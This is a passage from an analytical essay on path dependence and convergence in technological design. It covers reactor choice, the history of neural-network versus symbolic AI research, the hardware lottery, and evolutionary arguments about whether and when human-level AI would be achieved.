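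A design can keep its lead over a rival that would be cheaper with equal experience. Suppose the cost of a type of reactor falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles, and that builders have completed eight times as many light-water reactors as reactors of a rival type. After those three extra doublings, light water costs 0.8³, or 51%, of its original price. A rival that would be 30% cheaper with equal experience costs 70% of that original price. Buyers who compare current prices will choose light water, and each purchase will widen the price gap.

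American reactors became more expensive during the 1970s, so this kind of learning can only be part of the explanation. Nobody built a rival design on the same scale, so it is also hard to show that one would have been better. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its Dungeness B station took nearly twenty years to produce any power. Canada has run heavy-water reactors successfully for decades. Soviet engineers also chose pressurised light water for submarines and for many of their power stations, which suggests the design had real advantages.

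Cowan's case therefore strongly suggests that early events influenced which reactor most countries adopted, but only weakly that they adopted the wrong one. It is better evidence of path dependence than the keyboard is, because the rival reactors differ in important ways and the Navy chose among them for a purpose that most later buyers did not share. Existing equipment can also influence choices in other fields, including the choice of AI methods.

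### When separate efforts should meet

Separate groups are most likely to reach the same design when physical constraints leave few options. Ting's and Richter's groups had to find a particle with the same mass. Keyboard designers had to suit human hands, so people nearly everywhere type with their fingers on rows of separate keys, but nothing required one order of letters. Two designs can therefore share a general plan and differ in their details, so how far they have converged depends on the level of detail at which we compare them.

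The groups also need the same clear test. Aircraft inventors could all see whether a machine flew. Naval engineers and electricity companies wanted different things from a reactor, so the best design for one need not have been the best for the other.

When the parts of a design depend on each other, builders are less likely to converge on the same design. Those who start from different designs can get stuck on different ones that no change to a single part would improve. They are more likely to converge if they understand the connections well enough to change several parts at once.

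Even groups that start with poor designs can later converge on the same good one if switching is easy. A mathematician can adopt someone else's better proof in an afternoon. Switching is harder for a company that has built a reactor, because it will want to run it for decades and its engineers, suppliers and inspectors all know that type.

A field can succeed without meeting any of these conditions. Suppose 50 designs in a million work and groups try designs at random. A group will need about 20,000 trials on average to find one that works, but two successful groups will have the same design only 2% of the time. If only one design in a million works, every successful group will have the same one, but finding it will take about a million trials on average. Groups may therefore keep disagreeing about the best design even when the problem is easy, and they may never solve a problem that has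 only one solution.

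## How AI research has searched for its designs

For most of its history, AI research had two main programmes. In symbolic AI, researchers write programs that represent knowledge as symbols and manipulate them by explicit rules. In neural network research, they instead build networks of many simple connected units and train them on examples. Most researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970, but nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

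### The perceptron

Each unit in an early neural network multiplied its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, added up the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used such units in the perceptron, a machine that changed its own weights when it gave a wrong answer. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version he built, which had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to adjust the weights.

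In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading symbolic researchers at MIT, proved in their book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some simple tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", in which a unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both are on.

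A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and a final unit can switch on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew that extra layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them, because when the final answer was wrong, it was unclear which of the earlier units had caused the error.

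Minsky and Papert expected networks with more layers to be no better. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) points out that this was only their "intuitive judgement" and that their proofs did not cover such networks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, made much the same objection in 1970, but by then few people were paying attention.

### Why researchers gave up

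Many accounts credit Minsky and Papert's book with ending the first period of neural network research. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the decline had begun earlier. By the time the book appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University and another group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved on to other work. They had failed to train networks with several layers, and Minsky and Papert's arguments had been circulating for years.

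Rosenblatt carried on. His last perceptron project, Tobermory, was meant to see, hear and speak, and its equipment filled a large room. But his main supporter, the US Office of Naval Research, had only about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. ARPA provided about 75% of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

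Papert later described the contest, with some irony, in a fairy tale reprinted in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, get on well until the rich Lord DARPA arrives. The artificial sister wants his money for herself, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

Symbolic AI also suited the available computers better. The early neural network machines were partly analogue, and by about 1965 digital computers had overtaken analogue ones. A digital computer of the time carried out one operation after another, which suited rule-based programs but was a slow way to simulate a network whose units all work at once.

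Olazaran concludes that researchers rejected neural networks through a social process, in which one side gathered more money, machines and supporters than the other. He also concludes, correctly, that the limits of single-layer networks did not logically justify rejecting the whole approach. But he follows sociologists of science who refuse on principle to explain the end of a controversy by the technical superiority of one side, so he was unlikely to find that technical superiority mattered. The leading groups had tried and failed to train networks with several layers, which was a good reason to work on something else, though it did not show that nobody would ever succeed.

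### The revival

A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. Much of this work was closer to psychology or neuroscience than to AI, and a larger share of it came from Europe than before.

In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gave an influential argument for returning to networks. A brain cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, but a person can recognise a face in a few hundred, so the brain must do this in fewer than about 100 steps. AI programs of the time needed millions. The brain can presumably use so few steps only because huge numbers of cells work at once.

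In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train a network with several layers. Their method, backpropagation, uses units that respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly, so a small change to any weight slightly changes the final answer. The program compares that answer with the correct one and calculates how the error would change if each weight in the last layer changed. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the first. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with more examples.

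Several people found backpropagation independently. Cardon and colleagues list versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985. Werbos met considerable resistance when he tried to apply his version to neural networks.

The field grew quickly after 1986. About 200 people attended a neural network meeting at Snowbird, Utah, that year, and 1,500 came to the first large conference, in San Diego in 1987. Widrow told Olazaran that when a speaker at Snowbird mentioned something "Widrow" had done in 1963, he raised his hand and introduced himself because nobody there knew him. DARPA also reconsidered, though cautiously. A study it commissioned led to a proposal to spend $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

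### A second lean period

Cardon and colleagues collected about 65,500 publications on symbolic methods and 106,300 on neural networks, and compared how often each group was cited over time. Neural networks were cited more in the early years, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again since the mid-1990s.

Yet the researchers who developed today's networks had a hard time between 1995 and 2007. Conferences rejected their papers, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research was almost their only institutional supporter. The citation counts don't show this because the support-vector machine had replaced symbolic AI as the main rival, and Cardon and colleagues did not include that statistical method in either group. Their search also picked up engineers and scientists who used neural networks as a tool, and who could have been numerous even while machine-learning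 specialists looked down on the networks.

Support-vector machines worked very well on small datasets, and their training was guaranteed to find the weights with the lowest error, because their error surface has a single low point. A neural network's error surface has many, and training may stop at a poor one, just as a search for the highest point may stop at a local peak. Reviewers repeatedly objected to neural networks on these grounds. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference turned them down, the neural network researchers held their own meeting nearby, where LeCun argued that a theory was at fault if it ruled out methods that worked better in practice.

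More data and faster chips settled the argument. In the late 1980s LeCun had used 9,298 handwritten digits to train a network to read postcodes. ImageNet eventually held 14 million labelled pictures. In 2009 researchers reported training networks up to 70 times as fast on graphics chips made mainly for video games.

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a contest to classify ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per picture, and their network missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when someone asked LeCun whether such networks differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s, he replied that they were exactly the same. That was an exaggeration, since the new network had a different type of unit and a new safeguard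 against overfitting, but the main ideas were old.

The guesswork moved from describing images to designing the network. Computer vision researchers had spent years working out how to describe edges and corners to a program, and the network learned to detect these itself. But its builders had to choose how many layers to use, how to connect them and how fast to change the weights, and they made many of these choices by trial and error.

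### What the reversal says about selection

The field twice turned away from the approach that later won, so selection among research programmes can go wrong. Giving up in the 1960s was less clearly a mistake. In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years for 35 years. If that rate applied from 1969 to 2012, computing became about 400 million times cheaper. Rosenblatt could not have built the 2012 network with any grant, and symbolic AI may well have been the better bet for the following decade.

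The relative merits of AI designs changed over time, whereas the height of a design on a fitness landscape normally stays fixed. Neural networks improved relative to their rivals as computing became cheaper and labelled data more plentiful, so researchers could correctly judge which method worked better at the time and still misjudge which would work better later. Neglect probably did cause some delay, however. Werbos had a form of backpropagation twelve years before the field took it up, and small networks would have run on the computers of the 1970s.

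Neural network research survived partly because not everyone judged it by the same standard. Psychologists and neuroscientists valued the networks as models of the brain, regardless of how well they performed against other AI programs. Funding also came from several sources, and the Office of Naval Research supported Rumelhart's group when nobody knew whether its work would produce useful results.

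Rosenblatt's case does not show that funders should have kept supporting him. Denicoff told Olazaran that researchers who lost their grants often said one more year and another million dollars would have been enough. Lakatos and Feyerabend could not agree on a rule for identifying which programmes deserve another year, and this history does not provide one. It also covers only one abandoned programme, which we remember because it was later revived. Nobody has counted the abandoned ideas that would have failed anyway, or the good ones that no one has revived.

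### More computing, or the right chips

Two well-known essays offer different explanations of why neural networks succeeded. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use more computing always work best in the end. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and search and learning succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

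Sutton thinks researchers go wrong because they plan as if the amount of computing available will stay the same. If it did, adding their own knowledge of chess or speech would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if that knowledge is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in computing, then at Sejnowski's rate of growth in computing, a program without it catches up in ten years on the same budget. After that it pulls ahead, unless the program with built-in knowledge can use the extra computing equally well. Sutton thinks that in practice it usually can't, because the added knowledge makes the program more complicated.

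If Sutton is right, building knowledge of a problem into a system helps for a while and then gets in the way. This counts against the view of research as guided design, but less than it first appears, because someone still has to design the search. Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, which looks for the same pattern in every part of a picture, and people built that knowledge about pictures into the networks. The 1997 chess machine judged positions partly by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Sutton's essay also sets no time limit, so a supporter can always say that a general method which is losing has not yet had enough computing power.

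In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. A good idea that does not suit the available tools looks like a failure, and progress suffers. Hooker warns that specialised chips are making it more expensive to try unusual ideas.

Suppose method A needs 100 million operations to solve a problem and method B needs 50 million, but the available chips perform A's operations ten times as fast. A then finishes in a fifth of the time B takes, although it performs twice as many operations. Anyone comparing the two would choose A, and chipmakers would have a reason to make the next chips even better at running it.

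Both explanations fit the events of 2012, since neural networks used a great deal of computing and also suited graphics chips. Hooker's better explains the 1960s, when neural networks lost out because the available computers suited symbolic programs. Sutton's better explains why the same kind of method succeeded in games, speech and vision, which have little else in common.

If Sutton is right, separate research communities with different kinds of computer should all eventually rely on search and learning. If Hooker is right, they might settle on different methods, much as the Navy's needs influenced which type of reactor power stations use. The best test would be to give each of several methods its own purpose-built chips and equally good engineers, but that would be very expensive and nobody has done it on a large scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's worry to transformers,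 the type of network behind most large language models. It suggests that chips built for transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a program refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one word after another.

Researchers have some influence over which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to anticipate future hardware and write algorithms for it in advance, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This is probably easier for a large company that designs its own chips than for a university group.

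Sutton and Hooker have both since questioned whether larger language models are the way to advance AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models use massive amounts of computing but also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a 2024 essay on computing limits in AI regulation, Hooker argued that the relationship between computing and performance is uncertain and changing, since small models often outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. Better methods can therefore substitute for computing, at least for a time.

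### Treating removed parts as mutations

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) statistically compares AI design with biological evolution, using 935 ablations from 161 publications. An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or change one component of a system and measure the effect. In 568 of the ablations, researchers removed a component completely. Performance got worse in 68% of these, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, 1–6% of mutations are beneficial.

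Spiro treats the difference as a measure of directed search's advantage over blind search, and concludes that the shape of the fitness landscape determines the rest of the pattern. The first conclusion does not follow. Researchers add a component to a system because they expect it to help, so if the system works better without it, they guessed wrong. The 13% therefore looks more like a rate of mistaken design choices than a sign of good guidance. Even as an error rate it is unreliable, because researchers usually publish ablations to show that their components matter, and they may leave out those that show otherwise.

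The 13% figure also depends on how Spiro collected the data. Of the 795 experiments that a language model extracted from papers, 15.3% were beneficial, while none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand were. Spiro thinks the hand-collected set was too narrow, which is possible. But the formula counts any rise in a score as an improvement, and for some scores, such as error rates, a rise means worse performance. Spiro does not mention correcting for this, and even a modest number of such errors would matter to a figure this low.

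The biological evidence is weaker still, because measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms, and Spiro generated artificial data for the others from published summaries. Spiro accepts that the resemblance in shape could be a general property of anything made of parts, because deliberate changes to ordinary software have effects with a similar distribution.

The study's second main finding is more relevant to convergence. Spiro lists 14 features of neural networks that different groups independently invented three to five times each. They include attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the task, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range. Each of these two still had four separate origins under a stricter rule that required different applications and no shared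 authors.

This is moderate evidence that some problems in building neural networks have few good solutions. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so Spiro treats the counts as upper limits. All the inventors were also already building neural networks, so their agreement is some evidence about how to improve them, but hardly any about whether people who had never heard of neural networks would have invented them.

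### Retesting claimed improvements

Researchers can also retest published improvements under equal conditions. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google did this for many proposed changes to the transformer, using one shared codebase. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that did help were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase, so some of the original gains may have depended on details of the software.

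In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Developers of newer optimizers had claimed that these trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. After Wen and colleagues carefully tuned all ten, including AdamW, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for networks with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for networks with 1.2 billion, a saving of about 9% in training time.

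Unequal tuning can make a new method look better even when researchers are honest. Suppose two optimizers are equally good and their results differ only by luck. A researcher who tries 50 settings of the new one and five of the old one will get the best result from the new one about 91% of the time. If journals publish the successes, the literature will contain many improvements that are not real.

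These retests do not show that selection in AI fails altogether. Narang and colleagues noted that relatively few of the proposed changes had come into wide use, so other researchers were apparently not persuaded by most of them. A developer who adopts a useless change wastes computing power and may notice that the change doesn't help. Widespread use is therefore better evidence that a method works than a published gain is, although a method can also stay in use because people already have the software for it.

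### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Two networks with different designs might still learn to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, this would be something close to convergence on truth.

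A network represents each item as a long list of numbers, and similar items usually get similar lists. To compare a picture network with a language network, researchers take captioned pictures and check whether pictures with similar lists in the first network have captions with similar lists in the second.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Larger networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and on several common measures of similarity, longer lists score higher by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce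 a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours. Chance has little effect on that measure. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share only 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, of neighbours on average.

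*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result needs a different description. The earlier comparison checked which items were neighbours at the local scale, but used numerical similarities for the whole collection. The new study used both measures at both scales. To compare neighbours across the whole collection, it found the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each network, then checked whether these links were the same in two networks. More capable networks agreed more at both scales about which items were related, but the trend weakened when the distances also had to match.

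Agreement of this kind does not necessarily mean that the networks are right. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) than on those most of them got right (0.830). Untrained networks scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612.

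Those scores come from one of the measures that chance inflates. Each list was thousands of numbers long and each group had only about 200 problems, so even unrelated networks could score highly. However, the nearest-neighbour measure also showed more similarity on the problems that most models got wrong, except in mathematics, where the models were more alike on the problems they solved, perhaps because arithmetic problems allow few correct methods. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of text, so even their genuine agreement may partly reflect what people have written rather than how the world is.

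### Disagreement over current designs

Researchers still disagree about whether today's designs are the right ones. Sutton objects that language models learn mainly by predicting what people would write, not by acting and finding out what happens. LeCun also doubts that predicting text is enough. In late 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Both expect neural networks to remain important, so their disagreement with the developers of language models is about what networks should learn and how.

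Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, questions whether people should design these systems at all. He argues that most researchers invent one component at a time and assume that someone will eventually combine them. He lists dozens of possible components and points out that a version of one that works well with some of the others may not work with the rest. In Kauffman's model, interactions like this produce many local peaks. Clune proposes that programs instead search for the network's design, its learning method and its training tasks.

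Clune had two main reasons. The first was that in computer vision, people initially wrote whole programs by hand, then wrote only the parts that detected features, and finally let networks learn everything, with better results each time. The second was that natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so at least one process of this kind can work. But evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of it a program could skip. When Clune wrote, a design found by automated search held the record on ImageNet, but the transformer, which people designed, became far more influential. Clune thought his approach was more likely to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain and wanted researchers to pursue both approaches.

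Supporters of a rival design may now find it harder to prove its worth than supporters of neural networks did. In 1986 a few researchers could demonstrate backpropagation on the computers they had. The largest language models cost far more to train than most research groups can afford, so a new design usually has to be tested on small models first. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best optimizers shrank as networks grew, and a design could just as well look mediocre in small models but excel in large ones. A company deciding whether to pay for a full-scale trial therefore has to rely partly on its researchers' judgement, as ARPA did in the 1960s.

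## Whether convergence justified confidence that AI would be achieved

Before 2012, people who forecast human-level AI had no design that nearly worked, so many of them argued from evolution. They reasoned that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, researchers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster.

### The evolutionary arguments

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that the evolution of genes produced intelligence although nobody was trying to produce it. He expected AI researchers to succeed because they are trying, and because ideas evolve much faster than genes.

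Natural selection has made far more trials than researchers could, although ideas may evolve faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. A thousand researchers who each tested a new program every minute for a century would make about 5 × 10¹⁰ trials. Most of the creatures were microbes without brains, so the relevant gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but still enormous. Researchers can make up for it only if each of their trials achieves as much as a vast number of nature's. Drexler's forecast therefore depends much more on how well researchers guess which designs will work than on how fast ideas spread.

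The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar case ten years earlier in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He accepted that culture has methods that genes lack, but thought that "the overall process is essentially the same". People try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines of work. He inferred that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he thought intelligent animals showed the same about thinking machines.

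Moravec also argued that inventors should get the power first and refine the wings later, since even a roof shingle will fly with a strong enough engine. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

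In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, wrote that current ideas might be inadequate even with a thousand times more computing power than Moravec asked for. As a test, he suggested that if computers lacked only speed, a slow one should still be able to see, but slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Nobody had a program that could see like a person even given two days to run, so researchers evidently lacked something besides speed.

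The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

He concluded that AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will be achieved within centuries unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. That makes his forecast much less likely to be wrong than Moravec's, but much less useful to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

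Chalmers saw that evolution might have needed enormous luck, so he reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck can now reject the first. Answering them requires evidence about how lucky our ancestors were.

### How lucky our ancestors were

Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and Bostrom, a philosopher, divide the argument into three steps: evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is not very hard for evolution; if so, it is not extremely hard for engineers; and if so, engineers will probably produce it before long. They accept the third step. They point out that the second needs some evidence about engineers, which biology cannot supply. They spend most of the paper on the first step, from the fact that human intelligence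 evolved to the claim that this was not very hard.

Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets, and will find that it evolved there. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect. It resembles the swindler's letters, since every gambler still on his list has seen a perfect record. The fact that we evolved may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was.

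Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Before you look at your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. This cancels the effect of finding yourself in the first ten rooms, so the probability of heads is one half.

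Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. In the example above, it favours that view by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any biological evidence we could ever collect. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion almost without looking at the world. That objection is reasonable, and those who share it have to look at the details of evolution on Earth.

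The most useful evidence comes from events that our existence did not depend on. Octopuses learn, remember and use tools, but their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from our ancestors. Evolving a fairly clever animal from a simple nervous system therefore seems unlikely to have taken extraordinary luck. However, all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and they may also have inherited some less obvious lucky trait from the same ancestor. The way an octopus thinks also may not extend to anything like human reasoning.

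Timing provides more evidence. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth has used about four-fifths of its habitable period. So among similar planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is

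0.8ⁿ.

This probability is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Earth's history therefore fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Earth's timetable would look the same even if a single step had been almost impossibly unlikely. It also matters which steps were hard. If the hard part was the origin of cells, engineers can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument survives with moderate support, or strong support under the Self-Indication Assumption. That seems a fair conclusion about whether engineers can build intelligence at all, but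 it provides very little evidence about when they will.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers might avoid the need for insight by running evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost by counting nerve cells. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴. Other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than nature. It would therefore need

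10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second,

for a whole year. Allowing for cruder and more detailed models of neurons, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. (Their figures for the crudest models seem to give about 10³⁴, so the lower end may be too low.) The fastest computer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate a century would bring them only to about 10³¹.

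An engineer could certainly be less wasteful than natural selection, which was not directed at intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say an engineer might reduce the computing requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to support a date for AI, since a reduction of 25 orders would lower the figure of 10³⁷ to 10¹², which is within a laptop's capacity, while a reduction of 5 would lower it only to 10³², which is far beyond any existing computer.

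### Other things people have tried to achieve

Steady improvement leads to a particular goal only if the goal is possible and researchers can tell when they are getting closer to it. Partial successes must also help with the next stage, and someone must keep supporting the work.

Inventors can converge on a design and improve it even when their goal is impossible. From at least the twelfth century, inventors in India and Europe designed wheels that were supposed to turn for ever. Many chose much the same design, in which weights shift outwards on one side and are meant to keep that side heavier. They also had a clear measure of progress, since better bearings make a wheel turn for longer. Cutting the energy a wheel loses in each turn from 10% to 1%, and then to 0.1%, is a tenfold improvement each time, but a wheel that does useful work for ever would have to create energy, which is impossible.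 In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines.

Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions don't change the nucleus. Better furnaces or acids could not have helped, and the gold-coloured alloys that looked like partial successes brought alchemists no closer to making gold. Physicists can now make gold from lead. In 2025 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei had knocked out three protons and produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over several years, too little to make anyone rich. An alchemist who predicted that people would one day make gold from lead was right, but not for any reason he could have given.

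Powered flight met all the conditions. Birds showed that it was possible, anyone could measure how far a machine flew, gliders taught the Wrights what they needed for a powered aeroplane, and inventors kept trying for a century. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* finds that someone who expected aeroplanes to arrive once engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have forecast well. Inventors needed only about a hundred designs, whereas an objector in the same piece suggests that they might have needed a search like evolution's, which took billions of generations to make birds.

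Birds were a poor guide to the method, however, and many early inventors mistakenly copied their flapping wings. Power alone was not enough, as Hiram Maxim found with his steam-powered aeroplane. Moravec gave human-powered flight as an example of how hard flying is without enough power. In 1977, only a year after he first wrote that, a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Condor* round a course of about a mile. The aeroplane was extremely light, and its clever design made up for the cyclist's low power.

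People who use flight to support forecasts about AI have chosen a quest that succeeded. Lists of great inventions leave out abandoned projects. The American government, for example, spent about 15 years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961. If 20 famous quests succeeded and 20 comparable ones failed, the success rate is 50%, but if 180 failed, it is 10%. Nobody has a complete list of such quests, so we don't know the rate.

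When Drexler wrote in 1986, brains were strong evidence that intelligence was possible, and researchers had kept working on AI for thirty years, although most had abandoned neural networks for part of that time. But they had no good measure of progress towards general intelligence, and nobody knew whether their partial successes would lead to it. It was reasonable to expect human-level AI eventually, but not to be confident that it would come soon.

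### The sceptics

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for assuming that any improvement in their programs was progress towards human intelligence. He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic, was right about the symbolic programs of the 1960s, many of which did well on simplified problems and then stalled. He was better than most enthusiasts at judging which approach would fail. But some first steps do lead to success, as the Wrights' gliders did, so the first-step fallacy is a reason to look for evidence that a method will keep working. By the 2010s there was some evidence for neural networks, whose performance kept improving as developers added data and computing power. Chalmers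 also noted that Dreyfus's argument applied to machines that follow symbolic rules, and that Dreyfus accepted a brain might work more like a neural network.

The computer scientist Erik Larson objected to the idea that progress was inevitable. In *The End of Science?*, a chapter of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argued that current systems rely on induction, or generalising from examples, while real intelligence also needs abduction, or inferring an explanation from what is observed, as Le Verrier did when he inferred an unseen planet from the path of Uranus. He thought induction could not be extended into abduction because the two are distinct. He called deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, "a dead end", and said AI could not develop general intelligence without a fundamental discovery. He also worried that belief in inevitable progress discourages people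 from looking for the new ideas that progress needs.

It doesn't follow that a system trained on examples cannot learn to make good guesses at explanations. A case from 2026 is hard to reconcile with Larson's view. For decades nobody outside the US National Security Agency could explain the "seed" numbers behind some widely used cryptographic standards. People had searched for a joke phrase that might have produced them. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result. This looks very much like abduction. Larson could reply that someone must have made a fundamental discovery since 2021, but unless he says what would count as one, his claim is very hard to test.

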